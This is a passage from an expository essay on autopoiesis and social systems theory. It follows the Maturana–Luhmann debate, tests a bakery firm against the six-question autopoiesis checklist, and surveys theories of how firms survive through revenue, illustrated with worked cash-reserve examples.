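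Maturana concluded from this that Luhmann's theory cannot explain social phenomena, since it puts the people who might accept one another outside the system. Luhmann thought this conclusion came from an emotional wish not to leave out the concrete human being. He also thought the alternative was poor sociology. If individuals are the components, a social system is only what he mockingly called a "collection" of interacting living systems, and he saw no way to build a theory of society on that.

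In *The Autopoiesis of Social Systems and its Criticisms* (2015), Cadenas and Arnold defend extending the concept of autopoiesis from biology to other disciplines. Maturana restated his position in response that year in the journal *Constructivist Foundations*. In *What Is Sociology?* (2015), he proposes that sociologists should try to understand how human beings come to leave the social manner of living in which they originated. Cadenas and Arnold answered that this concept of the social is too narrow because it excludes many of the subjects social scientists have always studied.

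They are right about that. The owner's instruction to start the dough at four involves giving and obeying orders, so on Maturana's view much of an ordinary working day at the bakery might not be social. But his argument about production doesn't depend on how he uses the word "social", so showing that his use is too narrow doesn't show that communications produce communications.

### Whether a society should serve its members

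The definition reflects a moral view. In his 1980 introduction, Maturana proposed that a social system is a collection of living beings who, in the course of keeping themselves alive, form a medium in which each of them can do so. He wrote that someone who takes part in the system's dealings without meeting this condition is not a member but is "being used by the social system". If they can't leave because their life is at stake, they suffer what he called social abuse. Whitaker quotes Maturana applying this to wage labour, where he says that a worker in a capitalist economy works for the productive society but doesn't belong to it.

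*The Tree of Knowledge*, which Maturana and Varela published in 1987, makes the same point by comparing organisms with human societies. Both consist of living components, but an organism allows its components very little autonomy, while a human society allows its members as much as possible. Unlike a liver cell, Marta has a life of her own, and a company that treated her like a liver cell would be a worse human society. In an interview with Pörksen, Maturana said that if individuals are only the background to a social system, they have the status of slaves, who must function without being able to complain.

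Luhmann replied to such arguments that ideas about what society ought to be are products of society, and that sociologists should describe them rather than start from them. Becerra and Giordano think that commitments of this kind, more than any technical point about autopoiesis, explain why the two men never agreed. The moral objection can't show that Luhmann's theory is false, because a company could treat its staff as disposable and still run on decisions that lead to further decisions.

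Maturana wrote that all kinds of societies are "biologically legitimate", though people will not find all of them equally desirable to live in. He thought that a human society left to itself drifts towards totalitarianism, because the relations that become fixed are those that keep the society stable, regardless of how they affect its members' well-being. In his view, avoiding this requires an ethical choice by people who can step back and look at the society they belong to.

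So Maturana does think an organization can do well or badly, depending on whether it serves the people in it, but that standard belongs to those people. If the bakery began to wear out its staff to stay open, Maturana would say that something had gone wrong for the staff. Nothing he wrote implies that closing would be bad for the bakery.

### Members who can leave

The German sociologist Peter Hejl, like Maturana, started from living individuals and asked what kind of system they form when they live together. In his 1984 answer, which Whitaker describes in full, Hejl separated three ideas that writers on autopoiesis had treated as one, and tested social systems against each.

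A self-organizing system arises spontaneously when conditions are right. Hejl thought that social systems do not arise this way, and that they can take many more forms than the natural systems he used as examples. A self-maintaining system consists of self-organizing systems that produce one another in a closed circle. Social systems do not fit this definition either, because people, rather than social systems, produce new people. A self-referential system organizes the states of its components in a closed way, as the brain does with the states of its neurons, though the brain does not maintain itself physically. Of the three definitions, this one comes closest to describing a social system, since people who work together shape one another's expectations.

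It still doesn't fit, because people, unlike neurons in a brain, belong to several social systems at once and can withdraw from any of them. If Marta works at the bakery, sings in a choir and has a family, all three groups partly shape what she expects of other people, and she can resign from the bakery. Hejl coined the term "syn-referential" for such systems. Their components are living individuals, but only insofar as they influence one another with respect to something they have come to see in a similar way. The bakers, for example, share an understanding of what counts as a finished loaf, and they belong to the bakery as people who act on that understanding and adjust it among themselves.

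Luhmann can use Hejl's facts to support his own view. If people were the parts of a company, their membership in several groups would be a problem, because a part ought to be in one place. Luhmann avoids this problem by treating communications as the parts. What Marta says at choir practice belongs to the choir, and what she says about the oven belongs to the bakery. Marta herself is in the bakery's environment, so when she resigns, the bakery loses someone from that environment, and its decision about how to replace her becomes a new part of the bakery.

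Hejl's case has another consequence, which this reply doesn't address. In 1980 he had defined society as a process in which individuals interact "under the primacy of self-preservation". By 1984 he no longer relied on this definition, and Whitaker explains why he was right to drop it. People do not usually die when they leave a social system, so what it preserves can't just be their lives. Saying that it preserves their roles, such as baker or shop manager, doesn't solve the problem, because a role exists in the eyes of observers, including the people who fill it, and a definition of the system should not depend on what observers see.

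Anyone who says that the bakery maintains itself faces the same question of what it maintains. The employees and the ovens would survive its closure, but a set of interdependent activities and decisions would end. Anyone who claims that the bakery has norms of its own has to explain how something could be good or bad for such a set.

### Whether sociology needs the concept

Hugo Urrestarazu, one of several other critics in the 2015 exchange in *Constructivist Foundations*, argued that extending autopoiesis to social systems ignores parts of the definition that Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe gave in 1974. Cadenas and Arnold replied that a field of research on social autopoiesis has grown up with little regard for such restrictions, and that science often develops through unorthodox uses of a concept. This is a good defence of the researchers' right to use the word, but it doesn't show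 that their claims are true, since a field can flourish around a misleading comparison.

Stewart's *Missing* (2015) raises the opposite worry, that calling societies autopoietic overlooks important features of human societies and damages a useful biological concept. Zeleny, one of Varela's original targets, went further than Luhmann. In *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only*, he treats every organism as a society of interacting components, which makes all autopoiesis social.

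King's *Does Social Systems Theory Need a General Theory of Autopoiesis?* (2015) raises a more basic doubt, finding it unclear which concept of autopoiesis Cadenas and Arnold want to extend and why an interdisciplinary theory should need that concept in particular. We can test whether the concept is needed by telling the story of the bakery's wedding cakes without the word. Each decision still draws on earlier ones and makes later ones possible, and nothing seems to be missing. "Autopoiesis" adds Luhmann's claim that this happens because the system produces its own elements, a claim that Maturana and Mingers dispute.

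### Which disagreements are only about words

Some of the dispute would disappear if the parties agreed on their terms. Luhmann wanted a general concept of autopoiesis, with life as one case and communication as another. He first removed what is peculiar to living things from the concept, then redefined it for society. He insisted that society has the same type of organization as cells but does not belong to the same class of systems. If Maturana reserves "autopoiesis" for molecules, Luhmann can use another word for a closed network of communications without changing his theory. Maturana's restriction of "social" to relations of mutual acceptance is also largely a choice of words, though he had moral reasons for it.

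The dispute over Varela's demand for a boundary in space is partly about definitions. If the general concept only requires some way for a system to distinguish what belongs to it, a company's decisions about membership and authority might be enough. But a membrane also keeps a cell's molecules physically together, which a staff list doesn't do for the bakers in a bakery. Bich and Arnellos also require molecular decay for autopoiesis, and whether the vanishing of Luhmann's communications is the same kind of instability depends on how the two systems work, not on which definition we choose.

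The disagreement about production is also substantive, and evidence could bear on it. If earlier decisions largely determine later ones, a company should carry on much as before when new people take over its posts, but if the people largely determine its decisions, it should change. The bakery could show some of each, since a new shop manager might keep the opening hours and the supplier but stop selling wedding cakes. The answer would then be a matter of degree, which is awkward for Luhmann, who held that a system either is autopoietic or isn't.

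Even if one side clearly won this dispute, that would not show that companies have norms, because neither the original concept of autopoiesis nor Luhmann's version includes any. Varela's concept of autonomy is more useful here because it identifies something that could fail when the bakery closes, even though every person and every oven survives. Applying it to the bakery would require showing that baking, selling, ordering and paying wages form a network of their own, rather than just part of a larger one that spans the town.

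## A business firm put to the original six-point test

Biologists have often tried to define life by listing properties such as growth, reproduction and metabolism. Hall (2011), in *Physical Basis for the Emergence of Autopoiesis, Cognition and Knowledge*, summarizes one list of ten properties and notes that some are neither necessary nor sufficient. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, offered a procedure instead. An observer works through six questions in order and stops at the first no. The questions concern how a thing's parts relate, so an observer can ask them about a bakery company as well as a cell.

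Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, reproduces the original wording. In plainer words, the questions are:

1. Does the thing have an identifiable boundary? If it doesn't, nobody can describe it.
2. Does it have components? If it doesn't, nobody can analyse it.
3. Do the components' properties determine how they interact and change within it?
4. Do the components at the boundary form it through their own interactions? If they don't, the observer is the one drawing the boundary.
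5. Do interactions among the components produce the components of the boundary? They may do so by transforming earlier components, or by transforming or joining material that enters from outside.
6. Do they produce all the other components in the same way, and does every component help to produce others?

A cell passes the test. The molecules of its membrane hold together through their interactions with one another and with water, and the cell's own reactions make them from nutrients. A car factory fails by the fifth question at the latest, because builders put up its walls.

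The last question is worded inconsistently. Its condition for a yes allows components that the system did not produce, as long as they are necessary and permanent participants in producing the others, but any system with a component it did not produce also meets the condition for a no.

The questions also leave open which parts to count as components. Maturana and Varela wrote that a machine's components "can be any", so long as they enter into the relations that define it. The table therefore tests the bakery three times, with a different choice of components each time, and continues past each "no" to show the answers to the remaining questions.

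| Question | People | Physical assets | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable boundary | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Distinguishable components | Yes | Yes | Yes, with disputed cases |
| Interactions determined by the components' properties | Yes, loosely | Barely | Disputed |
| Boundary formed by the components' own interactions | Doubtful | No | Yes, if the boundary need not be spatial |
| Boundary components produced within | No | No | Only on a weak sense of "produce" |
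| All other components produced within | No | No | Only on a weak sense of "produce" |

### The bakery as thirteen people

The early questions are easy to answer for the owner and the twelve employees. A staff list shows who belongs to the bakery, and Marta and Ines are easy to tell apart. How they work together also matters, which is roughly what the third question requires. Marta can bake and the shop manager can sell, but neither alone could open a shop full of fresh bread at seven. Whitaker quotes Maturana's explanation that, in a mechanistic account, a system's properties come from the relations among its components, not from the individual components.

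The firm first runs into trouble over how its boundary forms. In a cell, some molecules make up the membrane and others stay inside it. No group of employees forms an edge around the bakery, since nearly all of them deal with outsiders at some point. A customer at the counter stands closer to the ovens than an employee who does the accounts at home. One could reasonably reply that the staff draw the line themselves, because some of them hire and dismiss others, but that reply treats their decisions, rather than the staff, as the firm's components.

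Production is a more serious problem. The bakery gets its people from outside, but that alone doesn't disqualify it, because the fifth question allows a system to take in outside material and transform it, as a cell does with sugar. Perhaps the bakery takes in a pastry cook and turns her into an employee.

Bider, Regev and Perjons (2019), in *Linking Autopoiesis to Homeostasis in Socio-Technical Systems*, treat a firm's people, equipment, money and reputation as assets that wear out or run low, and connect each asset to processes that acquire, maintain or retire it. In their example, a management consultancy starts recruiting when consultants leave or approach retirement, and then trains the people it hires. In this model, the assets are the firm's "body", and the network of processes keeps reproducing it.

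"Reproducing" here means keeping up the supply. A household that replaces its broken plates does this without making any plates. If people are the components, the bakery acquires them ready-made. A cell turns the sugar it uses into other substances, but Ines was a person before the bakery hired her and will still be one if she leaves. The bakery may well have produced "someone who knows how this bakery takes cake orders", but that component is only part of what Ines knows and does.

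The bakery still fails the last question, despite its lenient wording. The owner might count as a permanent component that the bakery did not have to produce, but the employees cannot, because they come and go.

### The bakery as ovens, walls and a van

The bakery's physical assets do worse, failing the third question. An inventory can list them, and the shop's walls enclose most of them, but they hardly act on one another. For example, a baker has to carry the dough from the mixer to the oven. In a fully automated bakery, conveyor belts could carry it, and the assets would then pass the third question but fail a later one, as the car factory does.

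The walls do hold together through the properties of their bricks and mortar, but a builder chose what they would enclose, and the van parked on the street belongs to the bakery only because of a contract. The ovens and mixers did not produce the walls and don't produce one another. They help to make bread, which customers take away and eat. Selling it may pay for a new oven, but another company has to build it. The only asset that makes more of itself is the sourdough starter, which is alive and would grow just as well in a home kitchen.

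### The bakery as decisions

Decisions, which Luhmann chose as the components, do much better. A decision is usually the bakery's if the person who made it had the authority to do so. Decisions are also distinguishable, although the staff may disagree about whether Marta's late arrival was a decision.

The third question is harder. The notice period for wedding cakes gave Ines a reason to turn the couple down, but it did not make her do so, and a more soft-hearted cook might have accepted the order. Asking how decisions change one another is also problematic, because a decision in Luhmann's sense is over as soon as someone has made it. We can only ask which later decisions it makes possible.

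Decisions form a boundary of sorts, because decisions about membership and authority determine which later decisions are the bakery's. Decisions are not physically next to one another, so the original phrase "neighborhood relations" would have to mean that they refer to one another.

The fifth question allows for outside material but requires interactions among the components to do the producing. A cell meets this requirement when it transforms sugar, because the enzymes that do the work are components of the cell. The bakery seems to transform outside material too when it turns a couple's complaint into a shorter notice period, but people do that work, and they are outside the system if decisions are its components. Decisions therefore pass only in the weak sense that one decision makes another count as the bakery's.

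The last question also requires every component to help produce others. Suppose the owner decides to paint the back door green, and nobody acts on this or mentions it again. Luhmann could say that this never became one of the bakery's decisions, because no later decision built on it. The bakery would then pass this part of the test, but only because of how he defines a decision.

### Beer, Zeleny and Radosavljevic on why firms pass

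Stafford Beer claimed in his preface to Maturana and Varela's essay that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic, including firms, schools, hospitals and whole countries. His reasons were that such an institution survives, that its way of surviving meets the criteria for autopoiesis, and that it may change its entire appearance and apparent purpose along the way. Beer accepted that institutions must then be alive, which he admitted "certainly sounds odd".

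Survival alone is a poor reason to say that something passes the test. A stone on a beach may survive for a million years. It has a surface and consists of mineral grains, and the grains at its surface hold together without help, so it arguably does better than the bakery's staff on how the boundary forms. It fails because nothing in it makes new grains. A change in appearance or purpose, such as being worn smooth by the sea or used as a doorstop, doesn't make up for this.

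Beer could answer that the stone just lasts, while a firm has to keep replacing what it loses. This is a real difference, and Bich and Arnellos, who think autopoiesis requires unstable components, would also exclude the stone. But a system can have its parts replaced without producing them itself. If a farmer repairs a dry-stone wall every spring, it can stand for centuries, until almost none of the original stones are left, without having produced any of the replacements.

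Beer's case therefore rests on his second reason, that institutions survive in a way that meets the criteria. He writes that he read the whole book once just to check this at every point, and admits that his own work had predisposed him to think they do. But he doesn't show this checking or specify which parts of an institution he counted as its components.

He also thought that a system's identity consists simply in its continuing to exist. In *A Critical Review of Autopoietic Theory and Its Applications*, Schatten and Bača raise a problem for any such view within the original theory, which requires a system's organization to stay constant. A caterpillar, a pupa and a butterfly would then be three systems rather than one animal. Schatten and Bača propose that only a core of the organization has to last, namely the relations that keep the cycle of production going. A cat that loses its tail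 keeps this core, and the bakery might keep its own if it gave up wedding cakes. But we can't identify the bakery's core without first knowing what it produces and from what.

In *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only*, Milan Zeleny wants to base social autopoiesis on "acting physical components", which range from parts of cells to human beings. Bider and colleagues report that Zeleny's group has argued that all its examples of social systems pass the six questions. They also describe the three processes in his general scheme. Production makes new components, bonding fits them into the structure, and degradation is their ageing and dropping out. The bakery clearly has bonding and degradation, since it trains newcomers and loses people to retirement, but it lacks production if its components are human beings.

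Zeleny's broader claim that every organism is a society of interacting parts does not fill this gap, because some societies may not produce themselves even if everything that does is a society.

Radosavljevic (2008) makes a more promising choice in *Autopoiesis vs. social autopoiesis*, which applies the six questions to firms and concludes that they pass. On this account, a firm exists in a space of communication, and its components are the parts of its employees' communication that are specific to the firm. Marta's part would include what she says and understands as a baker there, but not what she says at choir practice. The bakery plausibly produces such components. When Ines arrived, she did not know what "the usual" meant on an order slip, and she learned it by dealing with her new colleagues.

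Radosavljevic also holds that a firm's self-production is tied to the bodily self-production of its employees. This is sensible, but it raises the difficulty with decisions again. Ines learned how the bakery does things by listening, remembering and trying things out, and the Ines who did this is not one of the bakery's components.

Mingers opens his chapter on organizations with Beer's claim and asks whether clubs and businesses really are autopoietic. Hall thinks that organizations do qualify, but lists Mingers's 1995 work among the arguments that the concept does not properly apply to social systems. Identifying the boundary is part of the difficulty. *The Contribution of Systemic Thought to Critical Realism* (Mingers, 2011) explains that boundaries become contentious when a system is physically spread out or has components that are not physical, such as ideas, and that they are most contentious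 for social systems. In the model that Bider and colleagues use, for example, a firm's "body" may include customers and suppliers whom the firm does not fully control.

### Choosing components without begging the question

The result depends mostly on what counts as a component. If the components are people, the bakery contains its producers but did not produce them. If they are decisions, the bakery might be said to produce them, but the people who make them are outside it. A cell avoids this problem because its enzymes help make other components and are also made by the cell. Counting people, ovens and decisions together would not help the bakery, since the last question requires a system to produce all of its components.

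Someone who wants the bakery to pass can therefore choose decisions as its components, and someone who wants it to fail can choose people. The choices that favour firms are also weak because they define the components by reference to the firm. We have to know what belongs to the bakery before we can pick out "the bakery's decisions" or the "firm-specific" part of Marta's talk. By contrast, a chemist can identify an enzyme in a test tube without knowing which cell it came from. Luhmann would accept this circularity, because he thinks a system determines its own elements. He may be right, but then the bakery's success on the boundary questions is not independent evidence for his theory.

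Maturana's later restriction of autopoiesis to molecules could instead beg the question against firms. His reason, given in a 2002 passage that Hall quotes, was that molecules form other molecules through thermal agitation alone, without a plan or any external support, and that no other kind of element does this. Decisions don't, since a written decision has no effect until someone reads it. But none of the six questions requires components to work without external support, so a defender of firms could fairly say that Maturana had added a condition.

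The fifth question gives a more neutral rule, that whatever does the producing must be among the components. An observer can adopt this rule before knowing how the bakery will do on the test, and it applies to both cells and firms. Under this rule, the owner and employees are components because they hire staff, set rules and answer complaints. The bakery did not produce these people, so it fails the test.

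Luhmann's defenders can resist this only by arguing that earlier decisions are themselves producers. The original wording counts transformation as production, and they could argue that authority transforms a remark into a decision, much as a signature turns a sheet of paper into a contract. But authority changes only what the remark counts as, while a cell that transforms a molecule changes the molecule itself, which then behaves differently wherever it goes.

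## How firms depend on revenue to survive

The bakery does not make its own bakers, but it has to keep them coming to work, which it can do only while money comes in. It is revenue-dependent, meaning that it will cease to exist unless outsiders keep paying enough to cover its costs. Economists and organization theorists explain this dependence differently and disagree about how much it matters whether anyone in the firm notices it.

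### What people give a firm and what they get

Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that people keep contributing to an organization as long as what they get is worth more to them than what they give up (Mano, 1994, *The Differences between Barnard's and Simon's Concepts of Organization Equilibrium*). Marta works nights at the bakery and in return gets a wage, free bread and colleagues she likes. If a competitor offers her a day shift, staying would also mean giving up that shift, and she may leave even though nothing at the bakery has changed.

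Herbert Simon, from whom Luhmann took the idea of a decision premise, counted customers as participants too. Each group's contributions provide the inducements for another group. Customers' money pays Marta's wage, and her work provides their bread. The organization lasts if the contributions are sufficient in both amount and kind. A bakery with plenty of money from customers still can't open if nobody is willing to work nights.

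Most of these people don't have to care whether the bakery survives. Simon thought customers typically care about what an organization provides, wage earners about their pay, and top executives about its size and growth. But whoever controls the organization has to keep contributions at least equal to inducements, whatever they want from it. An owner who wants to get rich and an owner who wants to give the neighbours jobs both need the bakery to stay open, at least for a while.

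Barnard thought that some of the surplus comes from exchange, when each side gives up something it values less than what it gets. For example, unsold rolls are worth almost nothing to the bakery at closing time but something to the staff. He thought that most of the surplus had to come from coordination, because thirteen people who divide up the work can produce far more bread than they could baking alone at home.

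Mano argues that Simon, both alone and with James March in their 1958 book *Organizations*, lost this part of the theory by treating the balance as a matter of whether participants are satisfied enough to stay. Everyone at the bakery could be satisfied this month while the owner pays them out of savings. The criticism seems a little harsh, since Simon did require contributions to cover inducements. A course note, *James March and Organization Theory* (He, 2025), also equates March and Simon's equilibrium with solvency, meaning that the organization can keep providing inducements. A bakery living on its savings couldn't do that for long.

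Barnard wrote that an organization's ends take shape on the basis of its own "good". Mano (1972), in *An Approach to the Organization Economy*, interprets this good as a balance between what the organization takes in and what it gives out. Barnard thought that nobody could check this balance item by item, because it includes things like prestige and friendship that have no common unit. In his view, the only overall measure is whether the organization succeeds or fails. A firm's balance is somewhat easier to assess, because most of what it exchanges has a price.

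### How long the money lasts

For a firm that pays its bills in cash, the basic condition is simple arithmetic:

next month's reserve = this month's reserve + receipts − payments

Suppose the bakery has 60,000 euros in the bank, takes in 50,000 a month and pays out 55,000. Its reserve shrinks by 5,000 euros a month, so if nothing changes, the money will run out after twelve months and the bakery will have to close.

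The owner could raise prices by 10 percent. If customers kept buying as much as before, receipts would rise to 55,000 and the reserve would stop shrinking. If they bought 10 percent less, receipts would be 50,000 × 1.10 × 0.90 = 49,500, slightly less than before. The owner could also borrow 30,000 euros, but the repayments would add to the monthly payments. The table shows how long the reserve would last in each case, ignoring any saving on flour when sales fall.

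| Change | Starting reserve (euros) | Monthly shortfall (euros) | Months until the reserve is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 5,000 | 12 |
| Prices up 10%, sales unchanged | 60,000 | 0 | No limit |
| Prices up 10%, 5% fewer sales | 60,000 | 2,750 | Almost 22 |
| Prices up 10%, 10% fewer sales | 60,000 | 5,500 | Almost 11 |
| Loan of 30,000, repaid at 1,000 a month | 90,000 | 6,000 | 15 |
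| Loan of 30,000, repaid at 2,500 a month | 90,000 | 7,500 | 12 |

With the faster repayment, the loan gains the bakery nothing, because the bakery has repaid the whole 30,000 by the time its money runs out. A loan helps only if the bakery uses the extra months to close the gap between its revenue and its costs, or if the lender will wait.

A firm's profit can also differ from the cash it takes in. Suppose a hotel that buys 20,000 euros' worth of bread a month from the bakery starts paying three months late. The bakery's sales haven't changed, but its monthly cash shortfall rises to 25,000 euros, and it runs out of money in the third month. Even a profitable firm can fail this way, while a firm with large savings can survive years of losses.

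### How firms can survive without foresight

Most economists in the mid-twentieth century assumed that firms choose whatever brings the most profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that this assumption gives no guidance when the future is uncertain, because each choice has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. For example, if one new oven would give a firm a higher average profit and another a lower risk of ruin, neither is simply the choice that maximizes profit.

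Alchian proposed that economists look at which firms survive. Firms that make a profit stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the highest possible profit.

To show how little foresight this requires, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of the drivers knew where the petrol was. If the stations were moved to another road, different drivers would get through. Someone who saw only the successful drivers might think they had planned well.

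He made the same point about long-lived firms with an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. In it, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players passed the game on to their heirs. A bakery that has lasted a century may therefore owe its age to luck. To tell whether it does, we would need to know how many bakeries opened at the same time and what risks they took.

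Alchian believed that the owners of real firms adapt by imitation and by trial and error, rather than acting at random. Owners copy what successful firms seem to have in common, which explains customs such as a standard markup on cost. Some copy imperfectly and innovate as a result. Trial and error is less dependable, because an owner may improve step by step and still miss something much better, like a short-sighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock in a heap. When conditions keep changing, an owner may also be unable to compare the results of different attempts, and learns only whether the firm is still in business.

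A rule such as "charge enough to cover your costs" doesn't solve the problem either. Alchian compared it to trying to control a car's speed by moving the speedometer needle. The baker can set the price of a loaf, but whether that price covers the bakery's costs depends on how many people buy the loaf.

Loss-making firms can survive for a time before they disappear. The bakery can make losses for twelve months before it misses a payment. The firms operating at any given time therefore include some that are already failing. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary theories of strategy makes the related point that the firms and strategies we see at one moment need not be the ones that would eventually survive selection.

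### Who gains power over a firm

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik were more interested in whom a firm gets money from than in whether it gets any. Their 1978 book, *The External Control of Organizations*, founded resource dependence theory. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) traces their account of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson. In this account, A has power over B to the extent that A controls something that B values and can't get elsewhere. Each side may have something the other needs, so power can run both ways.

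If the hotel that buys 20,000 euros' worth of bread a month asks for a 10 percent discount, agreeing would raise the bakery's monthly shortfall from 5,000 to 7,000 euros and leave it less than nine months before it runs out of money. If the owner refuses and the hotel goes elsewhere, monthly receipts fall to 30,000. Even if the bakery then saves 8,000 a month on flour and wages, its shortfall is 17,000 and it has about three and a half months. The hotel's manager therefore doesn't need to own any of the bakery to get the discount. She would have less leverage if no other baker in town could deliver fresh rolls by six in the morning.

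In a passage that Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes, Pfeffer and Salancik write that dependence makes outside control of an organization's behaviour "both possible and almost inevitable". Information and legitimacy matter as resources alongside money, though Pfeffer and Salancik thought legitimacy matters mainly when those who grant it also control information or material resources.

An organization also depends on several outsiders at once, and they may want incompatible things. The hotel might want every roll wrapped in plastic, which the bakery's walk-in customers dislike. Pfeffer and Salancik therefore saw managing an organization as holding together a coalition of supporters with conflicting demands. Managers can reduce a dependence by finding other buyers, merging with a supplier, forming alliances or inviting an important outsider onto the board. Pfeffer and Salancik also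 thought that growth helps, because a large organization has more spare resources and more time to respond to a threat.

Managers have to notice a dependence before they can act on it. Pfeffer and Salancik warned that people interpret their surroundings through their past experience and training, and can be wrong in systematic ways. An owner who has always thought of the bakery as a neighbourhood shop may see the hotel as a pleasant extra, even though it provides 40 percent of the bakery's receipts. Once people inside an organization recognize a demand, those best able to deal with it tend to gain power. A shop manager who gets on well with the hotel could soon have a say in what the bakers make.

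Wry and colleagues examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011. Most of the citations were ceremonial, and Pfeffer himself had complained that the theory was turning into a metaphor. But research on mergers, alliances, boards and the replacement of executives has largely supported the hypotheses drawn from it. This is good evidence that dependence affects what firms do. It doesn't show whether managers act to protect the firm or their own jobs, since either motive could lead to the same merger.

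### Populations of firms that change slowly

Resource dependence theorists assume that firms can adapt. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Hannan and Freeman doubted that firms could adapt fast enough and proposed studying whole populations of organizations instead. The main idea of this approach, according to Singh and Lumsden's *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990), is that strong pressures keep existing organizations much as they are, so populations change mostly because some organizations close and different ones open.

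Suppose a town's customers come to prefer sourdough. The existing bakers might all learn to make it, or the white-bread bakeries might close while newcomers open sourdough bakeries. After ten years, the shelves could look the same either way. Only the histories of the individual bakeries would show whether firms had adapted or been replaced.

In 1984 Hannan and Freeman argued that organizational inertia is partly a result of selection. Customers, lenders and courts prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they have done. To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to reproduce much the same structure from day to day, which makes it harder to change. Customers can rely on a bakery that opens at seven every morning with the same bread on the same shelves, but those routines also make it hard to turn the bakery into a café. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan,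 Pólos and Carroll (2004) prove that, in their model, the median level of a certain kind of inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations. Only observation can show how well the model fits real organizations.

The theory also offers an explanation of why new organizations tend to fail more often than old ones. People in a new firm have to learn their roles and how to work together, and win customers from competitors those customers already know. As the firm's routines settle, it becomes more reliable and less likely to fail.

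But failure rates could fall with age even if no firm improved. Imagine a hundred new bakeries, half of them weak, with a 40 percent chance of closing each year, and half strong, with a 10 percent chance. On average, 25 would close in the first year. Only 30 of the remaining 75 would be weak, so the failure rate would fall to 22 percent in the second year and about 19 percent in the third. Singh and Lumsden discuss this alternative and report that Hannan still found falling failure rates after allowing for unobserved differences between organizations. They also found that the pattern varies from one population to another, so age may partly reflect other things, such as skill or outside support.

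A firm's prospects can even improve without any change in the firm. Singh and Lumsden describe work by Glenn Carroll on markets where large size brings big cost advantages. When many large, general firms compete, some move into the edges of the market and drive out small specialists. When a few giants come to dominate the centre, specialists have room at the edges again. If three supermarket chains merged and stocked the same sliced loaf, a small bakery selling rye bread might recover without doing anything differently.

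### Failing to pay and noticing the danger

Saying that a firm must earn money to survive can mean that firms unable to pay disappear, or that a firm detects this danger and responds. Alchian's travellers and Hannan and Freeman's populations support the claim about disappearance, and both models work even if no traveller or firm knows what is happening. Pfeffer and Salancik's advice to managers and Alchian's remarks on imitation are about detection and response. Barnard's theory applies to both, since he described when an organization loses its contributors and what executives should do to keep them.

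A bakery that runs out of money can go out of business without anyone intending it. The miller stops delivering, the landlord wants the premises back and the bakers look for other work. Each acts for their own reasons, but together they remove what the bakery needs to operate. The same thing would happen if the owner did not know the money had run out.

To detect the danger, someone must read the accounts, or notice some other sign of trouble, early enough to act. Mano reports that March and Simon distinguished the point at which employees begin to voice dissatisfaction from the point at which they leave. Marta's complaints about the night shift could therefore warn the owner before the bakery loses her. Harter (2014) reports in *Herbert Simon on organizational decision-making for long-term survival* that Simon thought organizations have an advantage over other living things because they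 can decide consciously how to adapt, but warned that trying to find the perfect decision may itself threaten their survival.

If a bakery behaved differently as its cash reserve changed, for example by cutting overtime when money ran low and restoring it when the money returned, that would be evidence that it detects threats to its survival. Long survival isn't evidence of this. Suppose the owner always keeps a year's expenses in the bank because her father did. The habit protects the bakery from many shocks, but nobody is responding to them.

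Even then, the owner alone may detect the danger. Crediting the bakery with detecting it would be more natural if a standing rule required the bookkeeper to report whenever the reserve fell below three months' payments, and the shop manager then to stop buying new equipment. Such a rule could remain in force after all three people had left. Luhmann would call it a decision premise. It would also come closer to meeting Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent's adjustments come from the system as a whole.

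### Firms that live on something other than sales

The cash formula is true of every organization with a bank account, because it counts money from any source. The claim that a firm must earn its existence is stronger, because it means that the firm survives only by providing things people are willing to pay for. Many organizations survive for years without doing so.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms under socialism that lost money year after year and hardly ever closed. The state covered their losses through subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or higher official prices. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. A firm that must cover its costs from its own revenue faces a hard one. He emphasized the effect of managers' expectations. If the town council has always covered the bakery's 5,000-euro shortfall, the owner has less reason to raise prices, drop an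 unprofitable cake or bargain with the miller.

A firm with a soft budget constraint still depends on others for money. As Pfeffer and Salancik's theory would predict, the bakery now depends on the council, and its owner may gain more from lobbying the mayor than from improving the bread. The bakery can still fail to detect a danger, but the danger is now an election that could end the council's support, rather than a new competitor.

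Other firms survive because lenders are patient. Suppose the bakery owes 300,000 euros at 6 percent, or 1,500 euros of interest a month, but has only 1,000 euros a month left after its other costs. If the bank adds the missing 500 to the debt each month, the bakery can stay open while its debt grows. The bank may prefer this to admitting that it has lost its money. Economists call such companies zombie firms. Economists at the OECD have counted a firm as a zombie if it is at least ten years old and its earnings have failed to cover its interest for three years in a row.

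Any firm that meets this definition counts against a simple version of Alchian's claim, since it has survived three years without earning enough to pay its interest. Its lender may still have good reason to wait. If the bakery's earnings before interest rose from 1,000 to 2,000 euros a month within a year or two, it could pay its interest in full and begin to reduce the debt.

A start-up may have almost no sales. If its founders raise two million euros and spend 100,000 a month, they will need more money after twenty months. Such a firm survives because its investors believe it will be worth more later, so its founders have to maintain that belief as well as build a product. The start-up is still revenue-dependent in the sense used here if it relies on outside investors to keep paying. It might be better to say that it has postponed the need to support itself through sales, sometimes until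 after its investors have sold their shares.

An endowed charity can postpone that need indefinitely. If a charity that gives free baking lessons owns investments worth two million euros, and they yield 3 percent a year after inflation, it can spend 5,000 euros a month without using up its capital. The money comes from outsiders, such as companies that pay dividends, but their payments don't depend on the baking lessons, so the charity's income would stay the same even if it taught badly to half-empty rooms for decades.

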